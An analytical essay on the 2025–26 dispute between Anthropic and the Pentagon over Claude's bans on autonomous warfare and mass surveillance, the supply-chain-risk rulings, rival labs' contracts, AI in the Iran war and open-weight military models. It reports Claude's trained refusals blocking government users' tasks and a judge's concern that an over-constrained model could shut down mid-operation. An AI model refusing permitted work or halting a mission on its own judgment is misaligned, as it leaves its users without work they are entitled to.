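In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing Claude's use on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to remove most of the restrictions but kept the two bans.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave mainly technical reasons for the ban on autonomous warfare. He said Claude was not yet reliable enough for a task in which a mistake could kill people, and that Anthropic knew from its own tests how the model failed. His objection to mass surveillance was partly legal. He argued that some uses of AI could be lawful simply because legislators had not foreseen them. For example, a model can combine scattered records on millions of people far more cheaply than analysts can.

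On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", but said other suppliers had never raised such concerns. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. Otherwise the Pentagon would declare the company a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act, an emergency law, to make it provide Claude without restrictions. Lin later observed that the Pentagon was treating Anthropic as both a danger to national security and essential to it.

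Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, giving agencies such as the Pentagon up to six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. Government lawyers later conceded that no statute supported such a broad ban.

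The formal decisions followed in early March. Anthropic (2026) pointed out in its appeal brief that there were two designations, each under its own statute. The company therefore had to challenge them in different courts. The talks still continued. On 4 March, a day after Hegseth signed the formal finding, the Pentagon's negotiator, Emil Michael, sent Amodei new contract language and wrote that the two sides were "very close".

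### Two courts and two answers

Lin blocked the first designation in March and struck it down on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it, had given the company no chance to respond beforehand, and had no reasonable basis for expecting sabotage. The government had first warned that Anthropic might switch Claude off during an operation. When Anthropic showed that it couldn't do this, the government argued instead that the company might tamper with a future version. Lin noted that the Pentagon tests each new version before using it, and that many other software suppliers could attempt the same kind of tampering.

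In April, the federal appeals court in Washington declined to suspend the second designation while it considered the case. In reasoning quoted by MeriTalk, the judges weighed a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against having judges manage military purchases during a war. The Pentagon reaffirmed the designation in June, according to *US DoD reaffirmed Anthropic's supply chain risk designation, appeals court told* (Miller, 2026).

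On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld it by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). In the opinion, Judge Gregory Katsas relied partly on Claude's training. Anthropic admits that it builds restrictions into the model, and these had stopped Claude from doing tasks for government users "on more than one occasion". There had also been a dispute over whether the contract allowed the military to use Claude in an operation that was already under way.

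Lin's ruling describes only one case of refused requests, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a public health agency. It had been using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The dispute over the operation began when an Anthropic executive asked another military supplier a question. Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to that use.

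Part of the disagreement between the courts comes from the wording of the two laws. The statute in the California case concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system, while the one in the Washington case refers to "any person" who may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product to disrupt its use. A supplier that openly restricts its own product fits the second description more easily than the first. In her dissent in the Washington case, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson wrote that "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" was not the kind of risk Congress had in mind, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). Frazier's *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026) similarly criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words suggested a narrower meaning.

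The courts also drew different conclusions from the same history about what caused the designation. In a passage reproduced in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), the majority reasoned that it must have been Anthropic's refusal of the contract term, because the company had campaigned for AI safety for years without suffering for it. Lin concluded that it must have been Anthropic's public criticism, because the Pentagon had accepted the two bans for years without calling them a risk. Both arguments are plausible, because the refusal and the criticism came in the same week.

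On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's warning that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Clearinghouse's case record, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, still listed the case as open in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the full court to rehear the case because it had reversed three major pro-executive rulings since 2018.

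The lawsuits are about whether the government may punish a company for refusing its terms, so even a complete victory for Anthropic would not require the Pentagon to accept the company's limits again. Lin wrote that the department is free to choose its suppliers, and her orders did not require it to use Claude.

The appeals ruling matters more for other laboratories. Trained refusals are the safeguard most likely to reach an adopter, but the majority treated them as a reason to exclude the model. A laboratory that wants military customers now has a reason to train its models to refuse less, or at least to tell customers exactly what its models will refuse.

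### Why a government might reject a supplier's veto

A company that sets its own rules for military use of its AI makes part of the country's defence policy, but voters and legislators can't remove its board as they can remove leaders who use force badly. If Congress thinks autonomous weapons or mass surveillance are too dangerous, it can ban them for every supplier. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* adds that a supplier able to withhold or alter critical technology creates an operational risk even if it intends no sabotage.

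In 2022 Elon Musk declined a Ukrainian request to activate his company's Starlink satellite service near Crimea, where Ukraine wanted to attack Russian ships, because he said he feared escalation. Whether or not he was right, one businessman had affected the course of a battle. An AI supplier with worse motives than Anthropic's could use the same power to hamper an ally's defence.

Vague limits are also dangerous in combat. An officer might have minutes to decide whether a system that automatically shoots down incoming missiles counts as "lethal autonomous warfare" if one of its targets has a pilot. Michael said Anthropic's leaders had suggested in December that the Pentagon could phone the company for an exception. No commander would want to depend on that, though Anthropic may have meant it as flexibility. Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" that a model with too many constraints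 might shut down and cause an operation to fail, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

This is a strong reason to buy from another supplier, but a much weaker reason to blacklist one that states its limits openly and offers to help the customer switch, as Anthropic did several times. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* describes the company's fear that the ruling exposes others to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands.

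The appeal to law also has a gap, because much of what limits American military AI is Pentagon policy, which the department can change by itself. A 2023 directive, for instance, required weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but no American statute bans autonomous weapons. In his memorandum, Hegseth told officials to align existing AI guidance with the new strategy. "Any lawful use" therefore allows more whenever the Pentagon relaxes its own rules.

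The American government also attaches conditions to the weapons it sells abroad, so it accepts in principle that a seller can limit a buyer. It can fairly argue that elected officials set those conditions.

### The terms that rivals accepted

OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the ban on Anthropic. According to the extracts OpenAI published, the military may use its models for all lawful purposes, but the models may not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. After criticism, OpenAI added wording against intentional domestic surveillance of Americans. xAI had reportedly already accepted an "all lawful use" standard for Grok on classified systems.

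OpenAI's limit on weapons is weaker than Anthropic's because it depends on the customer's own policy. If the Pentagon stopped requiring human control in some situation, the contractual limit would no longer apply there. But OpenAI also said that its models would run only in the cloud, that it would keep control of its safety software, and that employees with security clearances would stay involved. Anthropic had no comparable safeguards for Claude Gov and relied on the customer to obey the contract.

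Amodei dismissed OpenAI's arrangement as "safety theater" in a leaked message to Anthropic's staff. He was writing about a competitor on the day his company lost the government's business, so his judgement is weak evidence by itself. Outsiders can't check how the safety software works on classified systems or whether OpenAI would let it block a mission. If OpenAI did let it block one, the majority's reasoning about Claude could apply to OpenAI as well.

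Rivals' willingness to sell determined how much Anthropic's refusal could achieve. Suppose that each supplier has a probability *p* of insisting on a limit, and that each decides independently. The chance that a customer finds at least one of *n* suppliers willing to drop it is:

**chance of finding a willing supplier = 1 − pⁿ**

If *p*, the chance that a supplier refuses, were 70% (an invented figure), a customer with one possible supplier would get its way 30% of the time, and a customer with four would get its way 76% of the time. Real suppliers don't decide independently. Each knows that a competitor will take the contract, and after February each had also seen what happened to the company that refused. Hegseth's memorandum makes suppliers even easier to replace, because it requires systems whose components the military can swap.

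A supplier has more influence when nobody else has an equivalent model. In April Anthropic announced Mythos, which was unusually good at finding flaws in software. Senior White House officials discussed it with Amodei in talks that Anthropic called constructive, and the National Security Agency, despite being part of the Pentagon, reportedly began using it. The government evidently wanted a capability that it couldn't yet get elsewhere. But such a lead usually lasts only months, and the Pentagon still didn't accept Anthropic's two bans.

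### Iran and the school in Minab

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February, the day after Hegseth announced the ban. The armed forces could keep using Claude during the six-month transition. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* reports that the military acknowledged using AI and said that people made the final decisions.

The best-known system was Maven, supplied by the software company Palantir. It combines satellite images, drone video and other intelligence to suggest targets. According to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026), Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. It reportedly included Claude at the time.

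One strike in the war hit a school in the Iranian town of Minab and killed about 120 children. American officials have given reporters several explanations, but by late November the Pentagon had not released the findings of its investigation.

| Possible cause | What is publicly established | What remains alleged or unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | The strike hit a school | Officials blame outdated information about the site |
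| Software | The military used AI tools in the war | Whether any AI tool suggested this target or missed a warning sign |
| Human decisions | The military says people made the final decisions | Officials describe ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI |

Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Amodei said in June that he didn't know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike. Palantir and Anthropic both have an interest in their answers, but Amodei's answer fits the undisputed evidence that Anthropic couldn't see how the military used its models.

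The pace of the campaign doesn't show whether people checked the targets properly either. A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds, but 50 teams working in parallel around the clock could have spent 72 minutes on each, and planners may have prepared many of the targets months earlier. How long people spent on the school, and which sources they consulted, would be much better evidence than the daily total.

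If the reports of outdated intelligence are right, the error resembles the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, which involved no AI of this kind. A language model could make such a mistake more likely by summarising an old record fluently and confidently, or less likely by, for example, identifying a playground in recent images.

Neither of Anthropic's two bans covers this kind of harm. If an officer approved the target, the strike was not lethal autonomous warfare, however little the officer checked it. The relevant safeguards were the Pentagon's own, such as no-strike lists, collateral damage estimates and the programme to reduce civilian harm that Hegseth had cut the year before.

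### How deeply the military has adopted AI

GenAI.mil has given American forces quick access to AI, but the bottlenecks that Steckler identified still stand in the way of deeper use.

The orders in Hegseth's memorandum also suggest, from inside the department, that it has not solved its problems with data sharing, staffing and security approvals. Hegseth orders commands to share data that they should have catalogued under a 2021 instruction, and requires officials who refuse a data request to justify the refusal within seven days. He also asks for plans to hire technical staff and for faster security approvals.

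The difficulty of removing Claude is a rough measure of how much organisations depended on it. The federal personnel office blocked access immediately, and the Treasury had removed the model by the end of the following week. The Pentagon allowed 180 days. Trade associations told the court that some contractors had built Claude's output into their products and didn't know how to comply. This suggests that parts of the defence sector used Claude much more than occasionally, though large military organisations are slow to replace any software.

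Slow adoption gives the Pentagon time to develop its own safeguards, but only if it uses the delay for testing. Some of the bottlenecks are themselves safeguards. A year-long security approval may be pure bureaucracy, or it may be how somebody discovers that a model leaks secrets. Hegseth's new board for waiving such requirements will have to judge quickly which ones are needed for safety.

### The Chinese military and downloadable models

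Anthropic could withhold Claude from the Pentagon, but the developer of an open-weight model cannot withhold it from armed forces once the weights are published.

Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers at institutions including the People's Liberation Army's Academy of Military Science had built ChatBIT, a tool for gathering intelligence and supporting operational decisions, on an early version of Meta's Llama model. They trained it further on about 100,000 records of military dialogue. Meta's terms prohibited military use, and the company said the use was unauthorised, but it had no way to withdraw the model.

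A few days later Meta announced an exception to its ban on military use that would let American defence agencies and their contractors use Llama for national security. The ban had already failed to stop the Chinese researchers.

Chinese forces have since had strong domestic models to choose from. In October 2025 Reuters reviewed hundreds of research papers, patents and purchasing records. It found a dozen Chinese military tenders from that year that mentioned DeepSeek and one that mentioned Alibaba's Qwen. The state-owned arms maker Norinco had also presented a military vehicle that it said used DeepSeek to drive itself on support missions.

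These records are better evidence of interest than of use in the field. A tender describes what a unit wants to buy, and a research paper may describe a prototype that soldiers never use. Norinco also had an obvious reason to advertise its vehicle. Chinese forces may have developed their own safeguards for these systems, but little about their testing is public.

The Pentagon can also get around a supplier's restrictions by using an open model. OpenAI released gpt-oss under a licence that doesn't forbid military use, so a government can run the model on its own computers without asking permission. The Pentagon still negotiates with laboratories because the best closed models are more capable. If open models were good enough for most military work, a laboratory's refusal would matter even less.

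American laboratories' usage policies are irrelevant to Chinese forces unless the laboratories can keep their best models and those models' outputs out of reach. Securing model weights and guarding against distillation are therefore more useful here than any list of forbidden uses, although these measures can only delay a rival, not make it more careful with the AI it already has.

### Whether laboratory norms would lower military standards

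Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer at the AI Now Institute who has also worked on nuclear plants, questions the assumption made so far that a military would be safer if it followed the laboratories' practices. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West argue that AI laboratories have replaced established ideas of safety with looser ones, and that armed forces may lower their own standards by adopting these looser ideas.

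Traditional safety engineers list the ways a system could cause harm in its intended use, decide how often each can be allowed to happen, and require evidence before anyone relies on the system. Public authorities usually set these limits, whereas AI laboratories mostly decide for themselves whether a model's test results are acceptable.

The American military's standard for system safety, MIL-STD-882E, requires engineers to rate each hazard by its severity and its probability. A hazard that could kill someone is "catastrophic". A hazard is "improbable" if it has less than a one-in-a-million chance of occurring during the life of an item. The greater the risk, the more senior the official who has to accept it. Nuclear weapons have a stricter requirement. Since 1968, designers have had to keep the chance of an accidental nuclear explosion below one in a billion over a warhead's lifetime in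 normal conditions.

Testing alone can hardly establish such figures for a language model. If a system has passed every test so far, the number of tests needed to be 95% confident that its failure rate is below *p* is roughly:

**tests without a failure ≈ 3 / p**

Showing that a system fails no more than once in 1,000 uses would take about 3,000 tests, and showing that it fails no more than once in a million would take three million. To run three million tests within Hegseth's 30 days, testers would need 100,000 realistic cases a day and a reliable way to judge each answer. They would also have to start again for the next model. Engineers normally avoid needing so many tests by analysing how a system works and adding independent protections, such as the sensors that keep a warhead's firing circuit disconnected. Nobody yet understands large language models well enough to analyse them this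 way.

Hegseth's memorandum gives some support to Khlaaf's argument. In it he weighed speed against "imperfect alignment", a term from AI laboratories that has no agreed unit or pass mark. An officer who had to accept a stated probability of killing the wrong people would find the choice harder to dismiss.

But strict military standards protect people only when the military applies them. The Pentagon removed the numerical limit on expected civilian casualties from its doctrine years before it bought Claude, and Sagan's research on nuclear accidents shows how far practice can fall short of the rules. Pressure for lower standards also came from the Pentagon, not just from the laboratories. In the dispute over autonomous weapons, Anthropic argued, much as a traditional safety engineer might, that its product was not reliable enough for this use, and the Pentagon replied that Anthropic had no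 right to decide.
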